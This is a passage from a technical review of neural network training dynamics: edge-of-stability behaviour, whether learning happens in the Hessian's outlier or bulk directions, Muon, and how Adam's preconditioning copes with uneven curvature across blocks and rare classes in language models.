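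They first had to deal with negative eigenvalues, which make the quadratic diverge at any learning rate. After the warm-up phase, the most negative eigenvalue was usually less than a tenth as large as the largest positive one. Cai and colleagues call this situation the edge of convexity. They cancelled its effect with a penalty on moving away from the checkpoint, which raises every eigenvalue by the same amount. (The ratio was much higher in some of Meterez and colleagues' models, perhaps because of nearly inactive units or different preconditioner settings.)

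With minibatch sizes of 512 and 1,024, a small model trained at the edge for much of the run. After the early phase of training, simulations below a certain minibatch size stayed bounded at every learning rate tested. Across five datasets, this threshold tended to be higher where the critical batch size (defined here as the largest minibatch whose final loss is within 0.3% of the best) was higher. Training also left the edge when the learning rate decayed, and after a large enough drop it didn't return.

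Meterez and colleagues varied both the learning rate and the minibatch size, each from a quarter to four times its original value. Where the original minibatch was a single sequence, they could only increase its size. They ran every combination with ten random orderings of the data. Their quadratic used $G$ in place of the Hessian, so it had no negative eigenvalues to cancel.

For models trained with minibatches of 1 or 64 sequences, doubling the learning rate and halving the minibatch reduced stability by about the same amount, as expected at the stochastic edge. For the model trained with minibatches of 1,024, only the learning rate affected stability, which suggests that the deterministic edge was the limit. Halving the learning rate made the simulation stable in every case, so each model's learning rate was at most twice the stable limit.

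The disagreement probably arises mainly because the simulations differed in length. Meterez and colleagues simulated 10% of the training tokens, which is about 4,600 steps for minibatches of 64 sequences. They report that Cai and colleagues simulated at most 50 steps. In the one-direction example, a run with $b = 1$ at twice its stability limit grows only 1.5-fold in 50 steps, which would hardly look like divergence. After 5,000 steps, it would have grown by a factor of about $10^{17}$. Growth is this slow only with small minibatches, so a short test is most likely to miss the stability limit when minibatches are small.

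When only the learning rate varies, an explosion doesn't show which limit training crossed, because a higher rate brings training closer to both. This ambiguity can't explain why Cai and colleagues saw no explosion at all for small minibatches. Their penalty might have contributed, since it raises the noise limit in flat directions by adding curvature without noise. They also set the learning rate for each minibatch size by a scaling rule, whereas Meterez and colleagues tuned it separately for each size.

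The longer simulations make the stochastic edge the more convincing explanation for small minibatches, but the evidence comes from a single model size. Meterez and colleagues also removed the 1% of sequences with the most extreme preconditioned curvature, because a single spike otherwise made nearly every setting diverge. Repeating Cai and colleagues' test on their larger models with a fixed number of tokens would show whether the edge at small minibatches holds more generally.

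The quadratic's stability matters only if the quadratic describes real training well. Meterez and colleagues trained on the quadratic from each checkpoint and measured how long it predicted the real fall in loss to within 10%. From checkpoints in the first half of training, the prediction held for at most 2% of the full token budget, and often for almost none of it. From the checkpoint 90% of the way through training, it held for 8% to 10% of the budget. These runs used a decaying learning rate, and the predictions were much worse with a constant rate. The quadratic predicts best late in training, when the lower learning rate has moved the model away from the edge of stability.

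### What changes under Muon

Muon, an increasingly common optimiser for language models, replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with a matrix whose non-zero singular values are all about 1. In ordinary gradient descent on a one-dimensional quadratic, when $\eta\lambda = 2$, a step leaves the loss unchanged, the next step exactly reverses it, and training is on the border of instability. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, found that these three things do not all happen together under Muon.

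They trained models with 22 million, 130 million and 1 billion parameters, mostly without momentum. In the 130-million-parameter runs, a version of sharpness adapted to Muon's steps approached $2/\eta$, as in gradient descent. The curvature along the steps that Muon actually took was much lower. If $s$ is that curvature, divided by the sum $\|\nabla L\|_*$ of the gradient's singular values, the average change in loss per step is

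$$\frac{\eta^2\,\|\nabla L\|_*}{2}\left(s-\frac{2\rho}{\eta}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the largest possible first-order decrease that a minibatch step achieves. The measured $s$ stayed close to $2\rho/\eta$, so an average step hardly changed the loss. That balance is less surprising than it sounds, because a run of about 40,000 steps can only lower the loss by a tiny amount per step.

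Successive steps were typically almost perpendicular, with median cosines between $-0.05$ and $-0.03$, where $-1$ would be an exact reversal. Larger minibatches made the cosine more negative, and momentum of 0.95 raised its median to 0.71.

Chen and colleagues also doubled the learning rate partway through training in the two smaller models. At first, the average step raised the loss, but later it again left the loss roughly unchanged. By the end of the schedule, the validation loss was lower than in the runs that kept the original rate. The point at which an average step stops reducing the loss is therefore a poor guide to the highest useful learning rate, although Chen and colleagues leave repeating the experiments with other random seeds to future work.

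## Does learning happen in the outlier directions or in the bulk?

During much of training, most of the gradient lies in the few outlier directions, but most of the lasting fall in the loss seems to come from the bulk. Both can be true because the loss can be steep in a direction without having much further to fall.

### A steep direction with little left to gain

The quadratic loss $L = \tfrac12(100x^2 + 0.01y^2)$ is sharp along $x$ and flat along $y$. The sharp direction limits the learning rate to $2/100 = 0.02$. At half that limit, a single step takes $x$ to its minimum, but shrinking $y$ tenfold takes about 23,000 steps. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest is called the condition number, and here it is 10,000. If the learning rate stays at a fixed fraction of its limit, the number of steps required along the flattest direction grows in proportion to this ratio. A Hessian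 with zero or negative eigenvalues has no useful condition number, but the same comparison works for any two of its positive eigenvalues.

Now suppose that training has reached $x = 0.001$ and $y = 1$.

| | Sharp direction | Flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Share of the squared gradient | 99% | 1% |
| Loss still to be removed | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| Share of the remaining loss | 1% | 99% |

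In general, a gradient component $g_i$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ corresponds to a remaining loss of $g_i^2/(2\lambda_i)$. In the next step with $\eta = 0.01$, 98% of the loss reduction still comes from the sharp direction, but the loss along that direction can be removed only once.

### The gradient moves into a small subspace

In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) measured the share of the gradient's squared norm in the dominant subspace, the span of the outlier eigenvectors. They used as many eigenvectors as there were classes. The share started small but rose close to 1 early in training for a fully connected network on MNIST, and for a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained with minibatches but measured the gradient and Hessian on the whole training set.

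For a wider range of networks, they used a cheaper measure, the cosine of the angle between the gradient $g$ and $Hg$:

$$\frac{g\cdot Hg}{|g|\,|Hg|}.$$

A random vector in parameter space gives a value near zero, while one in the dominant subspace gives an estimated value of about 0.87. The table gives averages over the last 1,000 steps of short training runs. The fully connected networks had two hidden layers of 100 units.

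| Network | Data | Overlap of $g$ and $Hg$ |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | MNIST | 0.96 |
| Fully connected, minibatches of 256 | MNIST | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | MNIST, random labels | 0.86 |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10, random labels | 0.86 |
| Convolutional with dropout, batch normalisation and an extra layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.93 |
| Convolutional, trained with Adam | CIFAR-10 | 0.89 |
| Fully connected | Noisy sine curve | 0.99 |

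The direct measurements are stronger evidence than these overlaps, because a gradient along a single eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue has an overlap of 1 no matter how flat that direction is.

The dominant subspace also changed slowly. After about 100 steps, later outlier eigenvectors still lay largely within the earlier subspace, although they sometimes rotated quickly inside it. The span of the next ten eigenvectors changed much faster. With ten classes, subspaces of up to nine dimensions were about equally stable, and larger ones were less stable. *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix* (2026) links this to the $C-1$ independent differences between each class's gradient and the overall gradient, which nearly span the dominant subspace. A training step changes each class's gradient by that class's Hessian times the step. If the class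 Hessians have little curvature outside the subspace, these changes stay inside it.

To first order, a gradient step lowers the loss by $\eta|g|^2$, and almost all of this comes from the dominant part of the gradient. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore suggested that learning may happen mostly in the dominant subspace. They didn't train with only that part of the gradient, and warned that doing so might change how training unfolds.

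### Training with only one part of the update

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, ran that experiment. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a two-layer transformer on 1,000 sentences labelled by sentiment. Training used squared loss, minibatches of 50 and small learning rates. Once the length of the gradient's dominant part averaged more than 95% of the full length (about 90% of the squared length), they continued each run in three ways:

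- With ordinary updates, the loss kept falling.
- With only the dominant part of each update, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly.
- With only the bulk part, the loss fell about as fast as with ordinary updates.

They recomputed the dominant subspace at every step, so an outdated subspace can't explain the failure. The networks also hadn't finished learning, since accuracy at the switch to dominant-only training was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer. Dominant-only training also failed with cross-entropy loss, and on a VGG11 and a small ResNet.

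### Why the gradient points the wrong way

Minibatch noise can keep the gradient large in a direction where training no longer reduces the loss. In the two-direction example with $\eta = 0.01$, if noise adds a random number with standard deviation 0.1 to the sharp component of each gradient, every step replaces the old displacement $x$ with a new one of typical size $0.01\times0.1 = 0.001$. The sharp direction still accounts for 99% of the squared gradient, but its contribution to the loss stays the same on average. Meanwhile, $y$ shrinks slowly and steadily. Updating only $x$ therefore makes no lasting progress, while updating only $y$ makes almost as much progress as updating both.

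Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, worked out when such partial updates lower the expected loss of a quadratic. For a single direction with noise variance $\kappa^2$, their condition reduces to

$$\eta < \frac{2}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{g^2}{g^2+\kappa^2}.$$

In the example, the limit for the sharp direction is 0.01, which equals the learning rate, so the expected loss in that direction neither falls nor rises. Even if the flat direction had the same noise, its limit would be about 2.

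The same paper predicts how much of the gradient lies in the dominant subspace. If noise is equal in all directions and the learning rate is small, the subspace's share of the squared gradient norm settles at the outliers' share of the sum of all eigenvalues. In simulations with 500 directions, 50 of them dominant, this share approached 1 as the gap between the dominant and bulk eigenvalues widened. Something else probably contributes to such strong alignment in real networks, because their bulk eigenvalues can make up a large part of the sum, as they did in Ghorbani and colleagues' ResNet-32. Noise that is stronger in sharp directions would be enough to produce this alignment.

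Song and colleagues tested the role of noise by switching the MNIST network from minibatches to the full training set at step 20,000. The share of the gradient in the dominant subspace quickly dropped to nearly zero. Switching the other way raised it close to 1 just as quickly. Yet with the same small learning rate and starting point, both kinds of training followed nearly the same path. The direction of the gradient at a single step is therefore a poor guide to where training moves over many steps.

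Gur-Ari and colleagues had considered an argument that predicts the full-batch result. On a quadratic without noise, each step multiplies a gradient component by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the sharp components die out first and the gradient shifts into the bulk. They rejected this conclusion for networks, partly because they took the bulk to be exactly flat, with no gradient there. That holds in their simplified model, a one-layer classifier whose examples within each class are identical, so learning in that model does happen in the outlier directions.

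At the edge of stability, the gradient can align with the dominant subspace even without minibatch noise. In full-batch training of the MNIST network with $\eta = 0.1$, the dominant share jumped to nearly 1 when the sharpness reached $2/\eta$. The weights then oscillate along the sharpest directions while the loss falls along others, as in Damian and colleagues' theory. Here too, dominant-only updates stopped making progress, and bulk-only updates worked as well as full ones.

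Results with momentum also suggest that the dominant part of the gradient keeps reversing. Standard momentum of 0.9 multiplies the effect of a steady gradient by 10, but roughly halves the effect of one that changes sign at every step. With a nominal learning rate of 0.01, the effective rate should therefore be 0.1 for a steady gradient and about 0.005 for an alternating one. In full-batch training of the transformer, Song and colleagues measured average effective rates of 0.083 in the bulk and 0.007 in the dominant subspace, although the rate in the dominant subspace varied widely from step to step. Adam's steps lay less in the dominant subspace than plain gradient steps did, and training only in that subspace also failed with Adam and momentum.

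### Replications and limits

Later experiments mostly confirm that the bulk part of the update is enough to keep training going. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) repeated the test on local SGD, in which several workers train separate copies of a network and periodically average them. Training with only the bulk part of the averaged step matched ordinary training and was sometimes slightly faster. In *BSFA* (2025), changing the size of the bulk updates had a marked effect on training speed, while smaller dominant updates made the loss fall more smoothly. *DOME* (2025) treats the dominant subspace as a nuisance to filter out.

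Removing the dominant part of the updates can make training unstable. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) used bulk-only updates from the first step, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy often matched or exceeded that of ordinary training, but at larger learning rates the loss frequently diverged early. This is probably because the dominant updates help keep the sharpness down. Song and colleagues found that the sharpness rose faster than usual with bulk-only updates and fell with dominant-only ones.

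Moving in most bulk directions does little to reduce the loss. *Hessian Surgery* moved a network 20 steps along a direction perpendicular to the outlier eigenvectors, and the loss stayed nearly constant. This doesn't contradict the projection experiments, because they removed only a few directions and followed the gradient in all the others. *Hessian Surgery* also started from a trained network, which had less left to learn.

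Training can work even in a very small subspace if it's the right one. Song and colleagues cite an experiment that trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 within 15 dimensions without losing accuracy. Those dimensions came from the path the weights took in an earlier training run. In the two-direction example, the same method would mainly pick out the flat direction.

For networks that solve differential equations, *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) proposes ranking the Hessian's eigenvectors by their share of the squared gradient instead of by eigenvalue. This ranking can select flat directions. In the two-direction example, it would still put the noisy sharp direction first, while ranking by $g_i^2/\lambda_i$ would put the flat one first.

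*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses "bulk" in a different sense, to mean the directions that training leaves almost unchanged, as measured by the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial ones. It found that training fails in this bulk unless the subspace has thousands of dimensions, which can seem to contradict the results above if its bulk is mistaken for the Hessian's.

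### Where a language model's remaining loss lies

A split into two subspaces is too coarse for a language model, whose eigenvalues fall gradually over many orders of magnitude. Meterez and colleagues instead measured how the gradient is distributed over the whole range of eigenvectors that they could resolve. They ran the Lanczos method from the gradient instead of a random vector, so that its weights gave the squared gradient components. Dividing these by the eigenvalues gives the distribution of the remaining loss, meaning the loss above the minimum of the local quadratic. They describe it by a power law,

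$$\frac{g_i^2}{\lambda_i} \propto i^{-\beta},$$

where $i$ is the eigenvalue's rank and $\beta$ is called the source exponent. In the part of the tail that they could resolve, $\beta$ was 0.1 to 0.2 for $G$ and 0.3 to 0.6 for the Hessian. Both figures are for the end of training and include Adam's rescaling.

Because $\beta$ is below 1, the remaining loss increases towards the flatter end of the tail. For $G$, each tenfold range of ranks contains six to eight times as much remaining loss as the one before. The squared gradient decreases slightly from one range to the next, since the eigenvalues fall almost as $1/i$. The gradient alone would therefore again understate how much the loss could fall in flat directions. The estimate for the full Hessian is harder to interpret, because a quadratic with negative eigenvalues has no minimum from which to measure the remaining loss.

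### What this predicts for the loss curve

The source exponent determines how the loss falls on a fixed quadratic. Suppose there are 1,000 directions with eigenvalues $1/i$, and the learning rate is 1. Gradient descent removes most of the loss in direction $i$ after about $i$ steps. The table shows how much of the initial loss remains when every direction starts with the same loss, and when the starting loss in direction $i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$.

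| Steps | Equal loss in every direction ($\beta = 0$) | Loss proportional to $1/i^2$ ($\beta = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 57% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 3.8% | 0.004% |

With $\beta = 2$, the loss at first follows a power law, falling about tenfold for every tenfold increase in steps. Theories of training often assume $\beta > 1$ because it gives a power law even with infinitely many directions. With $\beta = 0$, most of the loss remains until training has lasted long enough to reach the flattest directions. The loss then falls exponentially, and only 0.03% is left after 3,000 steps.

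For $\beta < 1$, Meterez and colleagues expect this exponential phase to begin after a time of order $p^s$, where $s$ is the exponent of the eigenvalues' power law. Noise then dominates the remaining loss, and averaging the weights over time makes the noise term fall as $1/T$, where $T$ is the training time. They fitted the losses of their tuned runs with a constant of about 2.502 plus a power of $T$, and nearly all the fitted exponents were close to $-1$.

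That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the power law for $G$ continued through all 168 million eigenvalues, $p^s$ would be about 80 million steps at a learning rate of $1/\lambda_1$. The longest run, with one sequence per minibatch, had only about 3 million steps. So either the power law ends much earlier, or training never reaches most of the tail and the fitted constant includes the loss that remains there. The prediction also uses a single quadratic approximation of the loss for an entire run.

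### How long a quadratic approximation holds

A single quadratic describes real training well only near the end of a run. To find where the quadratic fails, Meterez and colleagues compared it with a milder approximation that linearizes only the network and keeps the exact cross-entropy loss. They restarted training from saved checkpoints with each approximation and ran it for another 10% of the token budget.

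The table shows the share of the total budget over which each approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10%. The three figures are for models trained with minibatches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences. The highest possible share is 10%.

| Training completed at restart | Quadratic | Linearised network with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0%, 0%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.0%, 2.3% |
| 70% | 1.0%, 1.9%, 4.8% | 4.5%, 3.5%, 7.7% |
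| 90% | 9.0%, 8.4%, 10% | 10%, 10%, 10% |

Keeping the exact cross-entropy helped most at 70%, which suggests that much of the quadratic's error there came from changes in the model's predictions. At 50%, both approximations failed quickly, so the network's own gradients must have been changing too.

The quadratic approximation works partly because it leaves out $R$, whose negative curvature would make it diverge, as it did for Cai and colleagues. The source exponents for $G$ come from the end of training, when the quadratic approximation based on $G$ is most reliable. Earlier in training, the curvature changes too quickly to predict from one spectrum which directions the rest of the decrease in loss will come from.

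## Can an optimiser correct for uneven curvature?

Preconditioning rescales the gradient before each step, so an optimiser takes longer steps in flat directions and shorter ones in sharp directions. Adam rescales each parameter separately, which corrects only some of the unevenness in a language model's spectrum. How much it can correct depends on how the eigenvectors line up with individual parameters, and the eigenvalues alone don't determine that.

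### Newton's step and its approximations

A preconditioned step replaces $w$ with $w - \eta P^{-1}\nabla L$, where $P$ is the preconditioner. Newton's method uses $P = H$. For the quadratic $\tfrac12(100x^2 + 0.01y^2)$, it divides the gradient by 100 along $x$ and by 0.01 along $y$. The preconditioned curvature matrix is $H^{-1}H$, whose eigenvalues are all 1, so a single step with $\eta = 1$ reaches the minimum.

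Newton's method divides the gradient component along each eigenvector of the Hessian by the corresponding eigenvalue $\lambda$. On a network's Hessian, this fails in two kinds of direction. If $\lambda$ is negative, the division reverses the step, so the weights move uphill along that direction. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, the step can be far too long. For example, a gradient component of 0.001, perhaps from noise alone, and an eigenvalue of $10^{-6}$ give a step of 1,000 units, far beyond the region where the quadratic approximation holds.

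Replacing $H$ with $G$ removes the negative eigenvalues. Damping, which adds a constant to every eigenvalue, limits step length. A damping of 0.01 shortens the step of 1,000 units to 0.1. But it also slows progress again in every direction whose eigenvalue is well below 0.01, which includes most directions.

Storing $P$ is also a problem because it has as many entries as the Hessian. A diagonal preconditioner keeps only one number per parameter. Adam, for example, divides each gradient component by $\sqrt{\nu} + \epsilon$, where $\nu$ is a running average of that component's square and $\epsilon$ is a small damping constant. A block-diagonal preconditioner keeps a matrix for each group of parameters and ignores the curvature that links different groups. K-FAC uses one block per layer and approximates each block as the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one for the layer's input activations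 and one for the errors at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes two million numbers instead of a trillion.

These savings have a cost, which two small matrices make visible:

$$\begin{pmatrix}100 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}50.5 & 49.5\\ 49.5 & 50.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrices diag(100, 1) and [[50.5, 49.5], [49.5, 50.5]] both have eigenvalues 100 and 1. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry turns the first matrix into the identity. The second then has eigenvalues of about 1.98 and 0.02, and their ratio is still 100. Both matrices have the same spectral density, so we can't use it to predict whether a diagonal preconditioner will help.

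### Batch normalisation

Changing the network can also change the curvature. Ghorbani and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation speeds up training by suppressing outlier eigenvalues, which were much more prominent in their image classifiers without it.

Ghorbani and colleagues gave two reasons why outliers should slow training. First, outliers limit the learning rate, so each step makes little progress in flat directions. Second, in a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, almost 99% of the squared length of the minibatch gradients lay in a few directions, which mostly coincided with the Hessian's outlier eigenvectors. The gradient was also nearly perpendicular to the straight line from the current weights to the final ones. Both effects were weaker with batch normalisation. They concluded that without it, most updates do little to improve the flat directions.

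The second reason is weaker than the first. Having a large share of the gradient in sharp directions doesn't make the part in flat directions any smaller in absolute terms. Song and colleagues' networks also trained about equally fast with and without the dominant part of the update.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested their explanation with a version of batch normalisation that uses full-dataset statistics. As they predicted, it brought back the outliers and slowed training. But this version needed a learning rate 100 times lower, and at least 400 steps at a rate of zero while the statistics settled. A rate that low would slow training whatever the spectrum looked like. The limit $2/\lambda_1$ doesn't explain the lower rate, because the largest eigenvalue was about the same in both versions. The experiment links outliers to slow training in image classifiers, but something else about the full-dataset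 version may have caused much of the slowdown.

### Curvature that differs between blocks

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes plain minibatch steps, usually with momentum, matches Adam on many convolutional networks but often does much worse on transformers. In *Why Transformers Need Adam*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason in the full Hessian spectrum but didn't find it. The spectra of two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, looked much like those of three transformers. All five were roughly symmetric around zero at the start of training and later developed a bulk and outliers.

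They then computed a separate spectrum for each block of parameters. The blocks were the groups into which the PyTorch library divides a model, such as the embedding or the query weights of one attention layer. At initialisation, the blocks of a convolutional network had similar spectra, while those of a transformer differed widely. The table gives the average distance between the spectra of two blocks.

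| Model | Average distance between block spectra |
|---|---|
| VGG16 and ResNet18 | 0.09 and 0.10 (order not specified) |
| GPT-2, already trained | 18.84 |
| MLP-Mixer | 34.90 |
| BERT | 53.38 |
| GPT-2 | 83.23 |
| ViT-base | 286.41 |

The paper calls this a Jensen-Shannon distance, which normally can't exceed 1, so the ranking is easier to interpret than the numbers. SGD fell further behind Adam as the distance grew. It also lagged behind Adam on MLP-Mixer, which has no attention layers. In a small network on MNIST, SGD did progressively worse as the researchers rescaled the layers to make them more uneven. SGD did better when fine-tuning the trained GPT-2, reaching a loss similar to Adam's, but more slowly.

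The clearest evidence comes from two quadratics with the same nine eigenvalues in three blocks:

- The uneven version has blocks with eigenvalues $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{99,100,101\}$ and $\{4998,4999,5000\}$.
- The even version has $\{1,99,4998\}$, $\{2,100,4999\}$ and $\{3,101,5000\}$.

Adam was much faster than gradient descent on the uneven version and about equal to it on the even one. Gradient descent should do equally well on both, because its speed depends only on the eigenvalues and the starting distances along the eigenvectors. So in this pair, Adam is faster on the uneven version because it can correct for the unevenness between blocks, not because the unevenness slows gradient descent.

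Adam corrects the overall scale of each block, but within the blocks of the uneven quadratic, its preconditioner raised the condition number by factors of about 7 to 19. Zhang and colleagues also proved an upper bound on Adam's training time and inferred a fivefold advantage here. But they treated the largest condition number within a block as about 1, although it is 3 for the block $\{1,2,3\}$. With the correct value, the bound guarantees only about a 1.7-fold advantage, with a probability of about two thirds. The proof also requires Adam to keep its initial preconditioner throughout, so the simulations are better evidence than the theorem.

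### Rare classes

Another explanation is that text contains a few very common tokens and thousands of rare ones, which SGD hardly learns. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and split the tokens by frequency into groups that each covered about 10% of the data. Adam lowered the loss on every group, while SGD made little or no progress on the rarest.

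A simplified version of their model shows how class frequency determines curvature. Each class $k$ has its own parameter $w_k$ and a loss $\tfrac12 w_k^2$, weighted by the class's frequency $\pi_k$. The Hessian is then diagonal, with the frequencies as its eigenvalues. With 10,000 classes and $\pi_k$ proportional to $1/k$, the 75 most common classes make up half the data. If every $w_k$ starts at 1 and the learning rate is $1/\pi_1$, gradient descent fits the most common class in one step. After 100 steps, the error is still 37% of its initial value for class 100 and 99% for class 10,000. About a third of the total loss remains then, and an eighth after 1,000 steps. Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, moves every parameter by the same amount, so the frequencies don't affect its progress.

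At the start of training, the curvature for each class in a linear classifier with cross-entropy doesn't depend on the class's frequency. It becomes roughly proportional to frequency only once the model starts to assign examples to the correct classes. The gradient for each class is then also proportional to its frequency, so dividing by the size of the gradient cancels much of the unevenness in curvature.

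Kunstner and colleagues also created the problem in image data. They added about 10,000 rare classes of five images each to MNIST by copying digits and stamping a barcode in one corner. Gradient descent had no trouble with the original dataset but made almost no progress on the new classes, which held half of the images. A ResNet18 on an unbalanced version of ImageNet showed the same gap between SGD and Adam. The gap also appeared in full-batch training, so the trouble with rare classes isn't only that small minibatches often miss them.

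### Neither explanation covers every case

Neither of these papers claims to have found the only cause. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations after tuning the learning rate and momentum for each optimiser. Adam kept its advantage on human DNA with a vocabulary of five nearly equally common tokens, so the gap doesn't require rare classes. The gap also remained when they replaced attention with convolutions in a language model. SGD's final loss was then about 10% higher than Adam's, compared with 8% higher in the original model.

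Conversely, SGD could beat Adam on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, even though that dataset has over 19,000 classes of very unequal size. They take this as evidence that differences between a transformer's components aren't enough to give Adam an advantage either. However, their vision transformer uses newer normalisation layers, which may have made the blocks' spectra more alike than in the 2024 measurements.

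In all the main settings, larger minibatches shifted the advantage from SGD towards Adam. The minibatch size at which Adam overtook SGD depended on the data and architecture, and was much larger for images than for text. This makes the earlier results easier to reconcile, because uneven curvature may favour Adam only once gradient noise is low enough.

### Is the Hessian nearly block-diagonal?

The spectra of separate blocks are most informative when little curvature links the blocks. Collobert reported in 2004 that the Hessian of a small classifier looked nearly block-diagonal, and attributed this to the cross-entropy loss. In *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead attribute it to the number of classes, $C$. Their blocks are much smaller than PyTorch's, since each contains the weights into one hidden unit or output.

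When a linear classifier gives each of $C$ classes the same probability, the Hessian blocks linking different classes are smaller in magnitude than each class's own block by a factor of $C-1$. Both kinds of block are multiples of the average of $xx^\top$ over the inputs, with weight $\frac1C(1-\frac1C)$ in a class's own block and $-\frac{1}{C^2}$ in a linking block. For networks with one hidden layer and random weights, Dong and colleagues proved that the ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal blocks falls as $1/C$ in the output layer and $1/\sqrt C$ in the hidden layer, under both squared loss and cross-entropy. They treat the curvature between the two layers separately. Under cross-entropy, it starts with a striped pattern that fades during training.

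Small linking blocks can still add up. In the linear classifier with 100 classes, each one is 1% as large as a class's own block, but each class has 99 of them. If all classes' weights change by the same vector, the linking blocks exactly cancel the classes' own blocks and the true curvature is zero, while the block-diagonal approximation gives a positive value. For a random direction, the error is about 10%. The error could be larger in a hidden layer, because the linking blocks shrink more slowly as $C$ grows and each unit has one with each of the other units.

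Granziol and Juarev measured the total effect of the linking blocks directly, using whole transformer layers as blocks. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector and looked at one layer's part of the result. Then they set the vector to zero outside that layer and multiplied again. If the Hessian were block-diagonal, that layer's part would be the same both times.

| Model | Layers | Relative error | Cosine similarity |
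|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text | 28 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek Coder, 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on code | 24 | 1.21 | 0.004 |

For a random vector, the contribution from other layers should be nearly perpendicular to the layer's own, so the squares of the error and the cosine should add up to about 1, as they do for Qwen. There, the other 27 layers together contribute about nine times as much squared length as the layer's own block, although each contributes about a third as much as that block. For DeepSeek Coder, the squares add up to 1.47, which is hard to explain by curvature between layers. If numerical noise dominated both products, the error would be about 1.41 and the cosine about zero, and the squares would add up to about 2, so noise probably accounts for part of that result.

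The four projects measured different things:

| Work | What counts as a block | Networks and stage | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | A PyTorch parameter group | Convolutional networks and transformers, mainly at initialisation | Differences between the blocks' own spectra |
| Kunstner and colleagues | The weights for one class | Linear classifier, during training | Size of the gradient and Hessian for each class |
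| Dong and colleagues | The weights into one unit or output | One hidden layer; proofs for random weights, pictures during training | Size of linking blocks within a layer |
| Granziol and Juarev | A whole transformer layer | Trained language models | Total effect of linking blocks between layers |

The results are compatible, because curvature can be weak between the units of one layer and strong between layers. Blocks can also have very different spectra whether or not they are coupled. But Granziol and Juarev's result limits what one can infer about a whole transformer from its separate blocks. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) repeats the block explanation for Adam's advantage, but acknowledges that the near-block-diagonal structure is unverified for convolutional networks.

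The result is also limited evidence against K-FAC, because the test used the full Hessian and K-FAC approximates a matrix like $G$. In a plain rectifier network, the output is piecewise linear in the weights of any one layer, so $R$ has no curvature within a layer and only links different layers. But $G$ can link layers too, as in the two-parameter network at $(1,1)$, where all four of its entries are 1. Repeating the test with $G$ would show how much of the error matters for K-FAC. Even a poor approximation of the Hessian can be a useful preconditioner, as Adam's success on the uneven quadratic shows.

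### What Adam does to a language model's spectrum

In the language model that Meterez and colleagues studied, Adam's rescaling removed the head of the spectrum with minibatches of 1,024 sequences, but not with minibatches of 1 or 64. They propose that Adam divides by the full curvature of the head's directions when minibatches are large, but only by its square root when they are small.

A single parameter with curvature $h$ shows why this might happen. Without noise, its gradient is $h$ times its distance from the minimum, so if the distances are similar for all parameters, dividing by the size of the gradient cancels $h$. With large minibatches, a hundredfold difference in curvature therefore disappears. In a small minibatch, the gradient is mostly noise. Under cross-entropy, the noise variance is roughly proportional to $h$ when the predicted probabilities are accurate, so Adam divides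 by something roughly proportional to $\sqrt h$, which only reduces the hundredfold difference to tenfold. This would also help explain why Zhang, Islamov and colleagues found that larger minibatches favour Adam, although they didn't measure Hessian spectra.

Adam only multiplied the tail's eigenvalues by a constant, which a different learning rate could also do, and left the tail's exponent unchanged. The exponent probably stayed the same because the tail's eigenvectors are spread over all types of layer, so each combines many parameters that Adam rescales by different amounts, and the differences average out.

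At a minibatch size of 1,024, Adam's rescaling also produced extreme outliers, both positive and negative. Rescaling can't change the number of negative eigenvalues, but it can make small ones very large in magnitude. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, the value used in these runs, a parameter with curvature $-10^{-6}$ has a rescaled curvature of about $-0.001$ if its gradients are typically around $10^{-3}$. If the parameter belongs to a unit that is almost never active and its gradients are around $10^{-7}$, the rescaled curvature is about $-9$.

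Meterez and colleagues haven't confirmed that inactive units cause the outliers, but they describe the same problem in the embedding layer, where a token that hasn't appeared for a long time has a $\nu$ close to zero. When the token returns, Adam divides its gradient by a very small number and the loss can spike. Recomputing the rescaled spectrum with a larger $\epsilon$ would test whether inactive units are the cause. In the example, $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ would shrink the inactive unit's curvature from $-9$ to $-0.1$ and barely change the active unit's.
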